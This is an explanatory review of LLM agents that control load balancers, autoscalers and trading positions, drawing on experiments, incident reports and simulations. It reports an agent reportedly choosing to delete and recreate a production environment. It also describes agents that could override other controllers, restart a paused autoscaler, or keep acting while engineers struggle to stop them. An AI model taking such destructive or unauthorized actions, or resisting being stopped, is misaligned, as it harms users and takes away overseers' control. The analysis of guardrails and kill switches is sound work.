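Chauhan and Pendyala tested 15 open-weight models with 0.35 billion to 35 billion parameters, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Of the 240 runs, 224 used a model and 16 used only HAProxy's round-robin or least-connections rule, neither of which reduced the errors.

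### Benefit and worst case

The best predictor of success was the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token. Most models with at least 3 billion active parameters cut errors by about 88% compared with the same fleet under HAProxy's rule alone, and larger ones did no better. The 3 billion threshold is approximate, because Gemma 4 E2B succeeded with 2 billion and Granite 4.0 Micro was unreliable with 3 billion.

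Among the smaller models, Granite 4.0 350M never drained a server, while Qwen3.5 2B found most of the faulty servers but also drained healthy ones. In total, all the models drained 355 faulty servers, missed 93 and wrongly drained 34 healthy ones.

Models reduced errors less in larger fleets, with a median reduction of about 90% with three servers and 77% with nine. In the nine-server fleet, models that eventually drained all three faulty servers typically took four to five minutes.

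In the worst run, Qwen3.5 2B with reasoning produced nearly eight times as many errors as no intervention. About 13% of requests failed in a fleet of three servers, one of them faulty. The fault alone can't explain this, because only 5% of requests would have failed even if the faulty server had received them all. The model may have drained all three servers, leaving HAProxy with nowhere to send requests. The guardrails allowed this, since a model limited to one drain per decision can still empty a three-server fleet in 30 seconds. Requiring a minimum number of servers in service would have prevented it.

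### How draining a server hides its fault

The error rate given to the model was the number of errors per second, which equals requests per second multiplied by the share that fail. Draining a server therefore brings its error rate to zero without fixing the fault, and lowering its weight reduces the rate by less. In an example from Chauhan and Pendyala, a server's weight had been cut three minutes earlier and its error rate was falling. The model wrote that the trend "suggests recovery", although the lower weight could also explain it.

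The prompt encouraged this mistake because it included an instruction to restore weight gradually once a server's error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. Every drained server eventually meets that condition. Hysteresis does not help, because the measured error rate falls to zero and so crosses any threshold for restoring the server.

The request totals imply that each server handled about 244 requests a second, so a faulty one returned about 12 errors a second. The program averaged errors over two minutes, which delayed the reading. The table works through one cycle in a three-server fleet, assuming that the model waits 30 seconds before responding to a change and restores the server at full weight.

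| Time | Model's action | Server's share of traffic | Errors per second in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Drains the server | None | 12.2 |
| 60 s | None | None | 6.1 |
| 120 s | None | None | 0 |
| 150 s | Restores the server | One third | 0 |
| 160 s | None | One third | 1.0 |
| 180 s | Drains the server again | None | 3.1 |
| 300 s | None | None | 0 |
| 330 s | Restores the server again | One third | 0 |

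The server would fail 5% of its requests at every point in the table. If the model first drained it 70 seconds into a run, this cycle would reverse the decision five times before the run ended. Chauhan and Pendyala counted an average of 4.1 reversals per faulty server and 0.07 per healthy one.

At least one server oscillated in 80.4% of the runs. In 149 runs, the model drained every faulty server at some point and never drained a healthy one, but in 83 of these runs at least one faulty server was back in service at the end. Only 30.4% of all runs ended with exactly the faulty servers drained.

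### Useful probing and harmful reversal

Restoring a drained server can be the right choice, because many real faults end and a fleet that never restored servers would eventually run out of them. In this experiment, every restoration of a faulty server failed because the fault was permanent, but the model could not have known that in advance.

The harm depends on how much traffic the controller sends to a server that may still be faulty. In the table, the restored server returns about 366 errors before the model drains it again. If it had a weight of 1 and the other two servers each had a weight of 100, it would receive about 3.6 requests a second. A 20-second probe would then cause three or four errors, about a hundredth as many, and would have only about a 2% chance of seeing none and missing the fault.

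The published counts do not distinguish brief tests of a server from reversals that shift a lot of traffic. A server counts as oscillating if the model restores it and then drains it again, even if it receives very little traffic in between. Restoring a server at a weight of 1 just before the end of a run also counts as a reversed decision.

The error totals suggest that many reversals added few errors. In three-server fleets, the median first drain came 59 or 79 seconds into the run, depending on HAProxy's rule. A model that did nothing before the drain and then kept the server out would allow 10% to 13% of the original errors. The median run allowed 7% to 10%, so models probably lowered the server's weight before draining it. Later restorations can't have added many errors either. Repeating the full-weight cycle in the table would have allowed 25%.

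The simplest correction is to report the share of each server's requests that fail, or "no data" if a server receives no requests. The share would stay near 5% at any weight, and "no data" would prevent the model from treating an idle server as healthy.

A controller can also test a drained server without risking users' requests. HAProxy's *health checks* page describes how the load balancer keeps sending test requests to a server it has removed, and restores it after a set number of consecutive successes. An example in HAProxy's *circuit breakers* requires 30 successes, one second apart, and then raises the server's traffic over 20 seconds. Thirty successes are weak evidence that a server isn't still failing 5% of requests. If test requests failed at the same rate as real ones, such a server would pass after an average of 73 seconds. Requiring 90 successes would raise the average to about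 33 minutes, but would keep a recovered server out for at least a minute and a half.

### Slower responses from the remaining servers

Draining a third of the servers gives each remaining server 50% more work. For models with at least 3 billion active parameters, the median response time stayed at about 12 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 40 milliseconds, compared with 16 without intervention, and the slowest 1% took at least 49, compared with 18.

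The slowdown was larger in larger fleets. The 95th-percentile latency was 26 to 28 milliseconds with three servers and 45 to 47 with nine. Chauhan and Pendyala attribute the increase to a larger share of servers being drained, but one of three and three of nine are both a third. Something else must have contributed, and the published figures do not show what.

Lowering a faulty server's weight instead of draining it would keep some of its capacity in use. At a 5% error rate, most of its responses are still good, so operators who value speed might accept a few more errors for faster responses.

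### What the guardrails blocked

The guardrails changed or blocked part of the model's plan in 194 of 11,889 decisions (1.6%). They limited weight changes in 120 decisions and extra drains in 62. The intervention rate rose from 0.6% with three servers to 2.4% with nine, where models more often tried to drain several servers at once.

Chauhan and Pendyala credit the limit on drains with preventing the worst overreactions, but they did not run the models without it. The limit never blocked a drain in three-server fleets, where the worst run occurred. The guardrails did little to reduce oscillation because they did not limit how soon a model could restore a server.

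A cooldown for each server would do so. Natanzi and Tang (2026) found in *Taming the Agentic RAN* that cooldowns longer than the loop's delay, combined with a rule against tiny changes, nearly eliminated repeated swings between two rule-based agents on a 5G test network. In the HAProxy loop, the cooldown would have to exceed two minutes because of the two-minute average. But a cooldown alone would not stop the cycle in the table, which already leaves 150 seconds between the drain and the restoration, because the model would still act on the same misleading zero after a longer wait.

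### Reasoning time and the control interval

Reasoning lengthened the control interval without reducing errors. The table gives medians for models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and for GPT-OSS 20B, which has three levels of reasoning effort.

| Setting | Tokens per decision | Decisions completed out of 60 | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 157 | 60 | 86.6% |
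| Reasoning on | 1,546 | 50 | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 166 | 60 | 88.5% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 689 | 60 | 88.1% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 3,428 | 27.5 | 74.0% |

At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS missed more than half of its chances to act. The fleet kept running while the model reasoned, so the model found faults later and acted on older readings. Across the other models, reasoning raised the share of runs that ended with the right servers drained, from 22% to 38%. It also raised the average number of reversals per run from 6.1 to 8.6, even though the models made fewer decisions.

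These results depend on the speed of the model and the hardware. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested newer models on simulated decisions about whether to accept a laboratory sample, where the system rejected the sample if the answer came too late. With a 2.1-second deadline, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning did best, because most of Claude Opus 5.5's answers were late. From four seconds on, Opus 5.5 with reasoning and faster, more expensive output did best. At standard speed, it typically took 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 on hard ones, so reasoning might be worthwhile in a 10-second loop with a model this fast. However, the study tested single decisions, and a load balancer's readings would be longer.

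Response time also depends on how heavily others are using the model's server. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a smaller model on one GPU from 8 to 56, the share of reasoning answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79% to 1%. A controller that shares a model server with other agents could therefore slow down while the load it manages is rising.

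Training can make a model better at choosing when to stop reasoning. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model that learned two simple video games in versions that waited for each move. When the games instead advanced after every 50 tokens, the model lost at least 97% of its reward. A copy trained under gradually increasing time pressure, with new observations arriving while it reasoned, lost 18% on familiar tasks. The researchers tested only games, but the same method could give a load-balancing model fresh readings before it acts.

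### A fixed rule for the same fault

Chauhan and Pendyala did not compare the models with a rule that removes servers that return errors. Such rules are common. Envoy, a load balancer, has one called outlier detection, and the settings in Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* can be used to estimate how it would handle this fault.

Envoy's default settings would not work because they let it remove at most 10% of the servers, which is less than one server in a fleet of nine. Raising that limit would not be enough. One default test is triggered by five errors in a row, which a server with a 5% fault has about a 4% chance of producing in a ten-minute run. Another flags servers whose success rate is more than 1.9 standard deviations below the average. When many servers share a fault, they lower the average and widen the spread, so the test reliably detects this fault only if fewer than about 22%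 of servers have it, and here 29% to 40% did.

Envoy has an optional test that removes any server whose error rate exceeds a fixed percentage. Suppose an engineer sets that threshold to 3% and lets Envoy remove up to 40% of the fleet. Each server handles about 2,400 requests in the 10 seconds between checks, so the first check would almost certainly catch every faulty server and no healthy ones. Envoy removes a server for 30 seconds the first time and 30 seconds longer each time after that, up to 300 seconds. If a faulty server stays in service for 10 seconds each time it returns, it would be in service for about 60 seconds of a ten-minute run, which would cut errors by 90%.

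By this calculation, a simple rule would do about as well as the successful models, at almost no cost. It would reverse its decision more often than they did, with five restorations and five new removals, but this does little harm because each return is short and the returns become less frequent. The rule needs at least five servers by default. It also has a weakness similar to the models'. If health checks are on, one successful check restores a removed server by default, and a server with a 5% fault would pass 95% of its checks.

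Both the engineer's rule and the model relied on a threshold set in advance. The engineer has to know that 3% is sensible, and the model's prompt described any server with an error rate above zero as a problem. The experiment therefore shows that fairly small models can apply a written rule to live readings, but it provides little evidence that they can replace such a rule. A model might have an advantage with faults that nobody has written a rule for, such as one that appears only in log messages.

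*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) compares a formula with an LLM for choosing settings in a simulation of loneliness in a population. The formula, which limited each change to 0.05, produced better results than the LLM, which could choose any value within the allowed range. The LLM's settings oscillated. The comparison used only four random seeds.

### Newer models and changing conditions

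In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents using newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) repaired between 40% and 79% of the failures in live test systems, depending on the agent and model. Each trial covered one incident and ended when the agent reported that it had finished, so it couldn't show whether the agent would later undo a correct repair.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, calling an agent every two minutes while about 60 overlapping faults appeared over an hour. The score gave credit for grouping related alerts, finding the cause and repairing the fault. A fixed table that matched each type of alert to an action scored 33.5 out of 100, higher than all but one of the 18 combinations of agent and model. The exception scored 41.3. It used fixed rules to group alerts and a model to diagnose them. No method repaired more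 than 2.4% of the faults before they ended.

In six of the 18 combinations, users experienced more errors and delays than when no agent acted. Part of that difference may be chance, because Tian and colleagues compared each run with a single recording of the system without an agent. For example, one agent appeared to make service 24% worse even though it took only five actions in three runs. The researchers chose the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly for their low cost. They did not report how often agents reversed their own decisions, so it is still uncertain whether stronger models would avoid the cycle seen in HAProxy. A stronger model might recognize that an idle server can't return errors, or more faithfully follow the instruction to restore it.

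The HAProxy runs also shared one random seed and one prompt. They show how the models differ under the same conditions, but not how much a model's results vary by chance or how much of the oscillation came from the instruction to restore servers. When a fault is permanent, the ideal controller drains the right servers and then stops acting. If faults came and went, that controller would waste capacity by leaving recovered servers drained, and probing drained servers well would matter much more.

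The fleet had a fixed size, so no autoscaler responded to the models' decisions. Suppose three servers are each 50% busy and a model drains one. The other two rise to 75% and the drained one falls to zero, so the average is still 50%. An autoscaler that averaged all three and had a target of 60% would add no servers, even though the two still taking traffic are well above that target.

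## Agents and controllers that change the same system

In the HAProxy experiment, only the model changed the servers' weights. In a production cluster, an autoscaler, a deployment tool and an agent may all have permission to change the same setting. If they aim for different values, each overwrites the others' values, and the setting keeps changing even when the load is steady.

### A conflict over the number of replicas

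Suppose a service has eight replicas that average 60% processor use, which is the autoscaler's target. Users are waiting because each replica accepts only a limited number of requests at a time. An agent correctly concludes that the service needs more replicas and sets the number to 20.

1. While the 12 new replicas start, the original eight stay near 60%, so the autoscaler leaves the number at 20.
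2. The new replicas begin to take requests, and the waiting ends. The same work is now spread over 20 replicas, so average processor use falls to 24%.
3. The autoscaler's formula gives 20 × 24/60 = 8. After about five minutes of such readings, it removes 12 replicas.
4. Users wait again, and the agent receives another alert. If it has no record of what the autoscaler did, it may conclude that its repair failed and set the number to 20 again, or to 30.

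The five-minute pause makes the cause harder to find. An agent that checks its repair after three minutes records a success, and the next alert looks like a new problem.

Lowering the gains does not resolve this conflict, although it helps when two controllers share a target. If the agent and the autoscaler each moved the replica count 30% of the way toward their own target at every step, the count would settle at 14, with the agent still adding 1.8 replicas per step and the autoscaler removing 1.8.

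The agent can avoid the conflict by changing the autoscaler's settings instead, so that only the autoscaler changes the number of replicas. If the agent raises the minimum to 20, the autoscaler still calculates 8 but keeps 20 replicas. If the agent lowers the target to 24%, the autoscaler calculates 8 × 60/24 = 20.

If traffic doubles, the autoscaler with the higher minimum calculates 16 replicas and stays at 20, so each replica receives twice as many requests and the waiting may return. The autoscaler with the lower target grows to 40 replicas. A lower target therefore suits this fault better, while a higher minimum suits a service whose replicas start slowly. But a lower target also shrinks the range of readings the autoscaler ignores from 54–66% to about 22–26%, so ordinary variation triggers more changes.

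### When a deployment tool restores the old settings

Many teams store their intended configuration in Git, a system that records every version of a file. A deployment tool such as Argo CD compares the cluster with the stored files and can automatically restore any setting that differs. Cloud Native Now's *When Your Cluster Won't Sit Still* describes how this conflicts with an autoscaler. When processor use rises, the autoscaler adds replicas. Argo CD then restores the stored number, and processor use rises again.

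Leaving the number of replicas out of the stored files ends that conflict. But the files usually still contain the autoscaler's minimum, so an agent that raises the minimum only in the cluster creates the same conflict over the minimum. The table assumes a stored minimum of three.

| Agent's change | Autoscaler's response | Deployment tool's response | Final number of replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
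| Sets 20 replicas | Returns to 8 | None | 8 |
| Raises the minimum to 20 in the cluster | Keeps 20, then returns to 8 | Restores the minimum of 3 | 8 |
| Raises the minimum to 20 in Git | Keeps 20 | Applies the new minimum | 20 |

A change in Git lasts and leaves a record that people and other agents can check. But it takes longer to make if a person has to approve it, as GitHub's engineers found when they had to reduce retries through a pull request during the August 17 outage.

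### The AWS outage of October 2025

Conflicting automation can cause serious damage even without an LLM. On October 19 and 20, 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in Northern Virginia that lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes it to ordinary automation and mentions no AI agents.

The outage began when two copies of a program wrote to the same record. The record listed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Before applying a plan for the record, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the current one. One copy was then delayed for so long that its check was out of date when it wrote to the record, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. The other copy, which was cleaning up old plans, deleted that plan and left the record empty. The automation could not repair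 the record, so engineers had to repair it manually.

An LLM agent that reads a setting, reasons for a minute and then changes it can overwrite a change that a controller made in the meantime. A safer system rejects the agent's change if the setting no longer has the value the agent read.

Later that morning, load balancers began repeatedly removing working machines from service and restoring them. AWS was starting new virtual machines, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The health-check system put some of these machines into service before those settings had arrived, so checks alternated between failure and success even when the machines were healthy.

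The alternating results also overloaded the health-check system. Its late checks triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a location that appears to have failed. Failover took more capacity out of service, and applications without enough remaining capacity returned connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Pacific time. At 9:36, engineers disabled automatic failover, which returned the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual machine service recovered. AWS also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. Such a limit works even when the controller's readings are wrong.

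### An agent that changes only the autoscaler's settings

*FunPilot* (Lin, Wang and Shahrad, 2026) tests an agent that leaves the number of replicas to the autoscaler, which makes a decision every two seconds. FunPilot runs on a serverless platform, which starts replicas when requests arrive and can remove them all when there are none. The agent changes settings such as the minimum number of replicas, the number of simultaneous requests the autoscaler aims for on each replica, and each replica's processor limit.

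Each diagnosis starts with an alert, for example that responses are too slow or average processor use is below 20%. Ordinary code first gathers measurements and recent changes, then sends them to the model, gpt-oss-120b. If one low-risk change seems sufficient, a single model call chooses it. Otherwise, one agent compares possible repairs and another reviews them. Guardrails reject any change that alters a setting not on an approved list or sets a value outside fixed bounds.

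After each change, FunPilot waits three minutes before responding to another alert. The autoscaler can make 90 decisions in that time, so the two operate on well-separated timescales.

FunPilot took an average of 6.04 seconds to go from an alert to new settings, but the slowest 5% of cases took at least 24 seconds. Each diagnosis cost $0.0082 on average. A 30-minute run needed about three diagnoses, costing about two cents in total, and saved about 38 cents of computing.

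Lin and colleagues tested FunPilot on ten workloads, some based on production traffic and some artificial. They started it with the most common settings from a production platform. Across eight of the workloads, FunPilot reduced the time that alerts were active by 70.9% and computing resource use by 38.3%, compared with keeping those settings.

The averages leave out two workloads. In one, requests failed because each replica could handle only ten at a time, and FunPilot reduced the share that failed from 79.5% to 7.8%. In the other, an outside service was slow and no available setting could fix it. FunPilot referred that problem to a person after an average of 3.1 diagnoses.

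Lin and colleagues also ran each workload with 36 fixed combinations of settings. FunPilot's average result was a better trade-off between alert time and resource use than any of these combinations achieved in six of the eight workloads, and it came close to the best in the other two. However, every baseline kept the same settings for the whole run, so the experiment shows that adjusting settings during a run helps, but not that an LLM is needed to do it. A simple rule that raised the minimum after a latency alert would have been a harder baseline to beat.

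Conditions got noticeably worse after 11.3% of FunPilot's 238 changes, mostly because traffic changed afterward. In about three cases, FunPilot added so much capacity to fix slow responses that it triggered the alert for low processor use. This could start an oscillation, but the next diagnosis usually corrected the mistake because the prompt included the agent's recent changes.

### Validated actions and joint plans

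*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) instead limits the agent to four actions: adding one replica, giving a service another 0.1 of a processor, evicting one replica from a busy machine, or restoring the previous version of a program. Either fixed rules or an LLM can choose the action. Ordinary code then checks the action's size, the available quota and the number of repairs already in progress. ARBITER also requires approval for every action, but in the tests a script approved everything that passed the checks.

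ARBITER's main results came from fixed rules. The researchers installed a faulty version of a program, and the rules restored the old one in all ten runs, in about 80 seconds. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler could not fix the fault:

- When the faulty version used extra processor time, the autoscaler added more copies of it. These kept throughput at the full 400 requests a second but left the faulty version in place.
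- When the faulty version was slow without using much processor time, the autoscaler did nothing. Throughput fell to 183 requests a second, compared with 398 under ARBITER.

Claude Sonnet, an LLM, chose the actions in five live runs where the fault was in a service behind the one users contacted. Sonnet and the fixed rules chose the right service every time, and the autoscaler never did. But users did not clearly benefit from Sonnet's choices. The typical 99th-percentile latency was 4.4 seconds with Sonnet, 2.4 with the fixed rules and 3.1 with the autoscaler.

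In other tests, the validator accepted 77 of 78 recorded model outputs and rejected one that asked for three replicas at once. It also rejected all 11 deliberately invalid inputs. So the models usually stayed within the limits, but an action can pass every check and still be the wrong repair. ARBITER can automatically undo an added replica or extra processor time, but only if replicas stop being ready to take requests. It would not undo a change that only made responses slower.

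Small actions can also conflict with an autoscaler. If ARBITER added a ninth replica to the service in the first example, average processor use would fall to 53%, just below the range the autoscaler ignores, so the autoscaler would remove the replica. Validation would limit the swing to one replica but would not stop it.

*MAS-H²* (Hamzeh and Vahdatian, 2026) avoids this conflict by using one program to set both the number of replicas and the number of machines that run them. Standard Kubernetes tools set these numbers separately, and the machine autoscaler adds a machine only after a replica has nowhere to run. MAS-H² forecasts demand every five minutes, then calculates how many replicas each service needs and how many machines are needed to hold them all. Although it is called a hierarchical multi-agent system, its agents are conventional software and it does not use an LLM.

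Under a repeating load, MAS-H² used up to eight replicas and kept processor use below 40%. The standard autoscaler used at most three, and processor use was typically above 80%. This comparison provides little evidence about joint planning, because Hamzeh and Vahdatian had set the standard autoscaler to target 80% processor use. A lower target would also have produced more replicas and lower processor use. In addition, each load cycle lasted only four minutes, so MAS-H² could not add and remove replicas within a cycle.

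| System | Use of an LLM | What it changes | Who sets the number of replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunPilot | In every diagnosis | Settings of the autoscaler and replicas | The autoscaler |
| ARBITER | Optional; fixed rules produced the main results | One of four limited actions | ARBITER and any autoscaler on the same service |
| MAS-H² | None | Numbers of replicas and machines | MAS-H² |

### Should agents respond to incidents first?

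Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond to every alert before an engineer does. Companies keep the number of alerts low because each one takes up an engineer's time, so they miss small problems that later become serious. Agents could check far more signals. They would dismiss false alarms, fix the problems they could and page an engineer for the rest. They would apply some fixes automatically and propose others as code changes for a person to approve. Tane is building a product that does this.

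Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects such agents to resolve many incidents. He worries about the incidents that an agent tries and fails to resolve, where its repairs make the problem worse and people join only after several repairs have failed. They then have to understand the original fault, the effects of each repair and the behavior of the agent, which may still be making changes. Hochstein predicts that people could end up fighting the agent for control of the system.

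Much of this disagreement depends on whether agents can tell when to stop. FunPilot referred the slow outside service to a person, but only after about three diagnoses. Lin and colleagues describe its main remaining weakness as overconfidence, because it proposed repairs without enough evidence. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, reports that Claude is very good at reading logs but still has trouble distinguishing causes from correlations. An agent with that weakness could confidently repair the wrong part of a system.

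Human approval would slow a series of failed repairs, but it works only if the reviewer understands the change. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), the head of a company that builds such agents says he would let one investigate at night, write a fix and wake an engineer to approve it, but his 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. Kalache (2026) writes in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers learn how systems fail by handling routine incidents. If agents take over that work, engineers will have less practice when a difficult incident reaches them.

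Some companies already use agents in a more limited role. The team that runs Amazon's coding assistant Kiro uses an agent to investigate production alarms, but an engineer decides what to do. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the company has Claude decide whether certain alerts can wait until morning. An agent that only investigates can't start the kind of struggle Hochstein predicts, although it can mislead the engineer or fail to wake one.

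### Has this kind of incident happened?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented incident in which an agent's repeated repairs made an outage worse while people struggled to stop it. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because companies publish few detailed incident reports and many agents still need approval to make changes.

The closest case is an outage at AWS in December 2025 that reportedly lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let the AI coding tool Kiro make certain changes, and it caused the outage when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. An AWS employee described a second, small outage after engineers let an agent resolve a problem without supervision.

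Amazon disputes this account. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, it blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. WIXX reported that Amazon also told Reuters the interruption was brief and affected one cost-management service in one of its 39 regions. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can choose a destructive action that proper access controls would have blocked. Neither account describes repeated repairs or conflict with the agent.

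*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some outages in November 2026 followed patches for security flaws that AI had found. AI increased the number of urgent patches, but this does not show that an agent made bad repair decisions during the outages.

### Stopping an agent during an incident

Engineers already have to stop conventional controllers during some incidents, as they did at AWS. Cloud Native Now describes a common routine in which engineers pause the deployment tool, hold the number of replicas constant and stop automatic changes to machines before they investigate. By its informal estimate, doing this by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes. Engineers may also miss a step or forget to turn a controller back on.

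Keeping an automated controller paused is harder if an agent can change the same controls. The agent might treat a paused autoscaler as a fault and restart it. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough, because an action already in progress can continue and another agent may not receive the instruction. A safer method is a single switch, outside the model, that removes all agents' permission to make changes but lets them keep reading logs and measurements.

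A limit on failed repairs can bring people in earlier. A cooldown alone doesn't do this, since an agent that waits three minutes after each change can still make nearly 20 changes an hour. A guardrail could revoke the agent's permission to make changes after two failed repairs, restore the last settings known to work and page an engineer. It should also count a repair as failed if another controller reversed it. In the first example, the agent would then stop after its second attempt to set 20 replicas, and the engineer would have a record of the autoscaler reversing both attempts.

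## Trading agents in markets run by algorithms

A company can switch off its own agents during an incident, but the agents in a stock market belong to thousands of separate investors, so only brokers and exchanges can stop many of them at once. Each agent's order moves the price, and other programs respond to the new price. Ordinary algorithms formed this kind of loop in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, and Wang and Saxena simulate what could happen when LLM agents join one.

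### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

A flash crash is a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours. In 2010, the US market fell about 9% and recovered within an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account, a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The account begins with a mutual fund company that decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the stocks it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US stocks.

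The company used an algorithm that tried to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, points out that this rule creates positive feedback. The algorithm's sales raised the volume, and the higher volume made it sell faster.

The strength of this feedback depends on how often buyers resell what they buy. Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and let B be the volume that has nothing to do with the algorithm. If each contract the algorithm sells changes hands h times in total, then

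V(t+1) = B + 0.09·h·V(t)

and the gain of the loop is 0.09h. If each contract changes hands once, volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If it changes hands five times, volume settles at 1.8 times B. Above 11 times, the gain exceeds 1 and volume grows every minute until the algorithm has sold everything or nobody is willing to buy.

High-frequency traders did much of the reselling. Their programs trade many times a second and avoid holding large positions. They bought the algorithm's first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

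| Time on May 6, 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, while trading nearly 140,000 |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilizes |
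| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

Other traders bought E-minis and sold stocks at the same time to profit from the price difference, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the sell orders were retail investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level.

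### The dispute over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the industry. One reason for doubt is that a sale of this size doesn't always cause a crash. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using both human traders and algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time. On May 6, the algorithm sold that many in 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast.

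The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about the next seven minutes, while the price was recovering. Its sales therefore can't explain the fall without the shortage of buyers.

The market was already under stress. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a growing shortage of buyers before the sale began. Accounts also differ on how the algorithm traded. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the algorithm never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite other researchers who found that half of the algorithm's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

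The role of the high-frequency traders is also in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the E-mini that day and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, held at most 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than these two groups could absorb.

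Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous days. This is evidence against the idea that a sudden change in their behavior caused the crash, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. They usually bought within seconds when the price rose and sold within seconds when it fell. The slower market makers did the opposite and kept what they had bought until after the pause. A trading rule that has little effect on an ordinary day can deepen a fall when one seller is much bigger than everyone who normally buys.

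The pause came from an exchange safeguard that CME Group (2010) calls stop logic. It takes effect when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. For five seconds, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executes none of them. It then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. IFM (2011) confirms that it began exactly when the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day. CME Group also points out that stocks, which had no such safeguard, kept falling after the E-mini had stopped. That comparison is the best evidence that the pause helped, though it comes from the company that runs the safeguard and concerns a single event. Buyers might have returned without a pause once prices were low enough.

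### How three models traded one position

No LLM agents took part in the 2010 crash. To estimate what they would do in a crash, Wang and Saxena recorded trading decisions by three small, inexpensive models and then used those decisions in a simulated market.

Each prompt gave a stock's recent prices, a holding of 300 shares and a limit of 600 shares. The model had to reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold. The prompts covered three stocks and nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The holding was either new or had lost 3%. Half of the prompts also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 resulting prompts three times.

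| Model | Sold after the headline | Response to price changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding had lost money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Bought after falls in up to 67% of cases with a new holding, and sold in up to 33% with a losing one |

When the models sold on the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. A different prompt, in which analysts summarized the situation and a risk manager urged caution, had little effect on this. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline instead reported a weaker forecast or the chief executive's resignation.

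The models were less consistent with hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything after reading a fake press release from 2000 about the company Emulex. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about two other hoaxes, a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It usually replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold on the 2013 message in only 28% of cases, and in most of its other replies it recognized the hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Apparently it had remembered the event rather than judged the claim, and memory would not help it with a new hoax.

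### The simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock that is always worth $100. In each second, the price changes by

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is the price impact, or how much each share traded moves the price. It starts at $0.0004, so selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 40 cents. λ rises with volatility, up to five times its starting value, to reflect how buyers became scarce as volatility rose in 2010.

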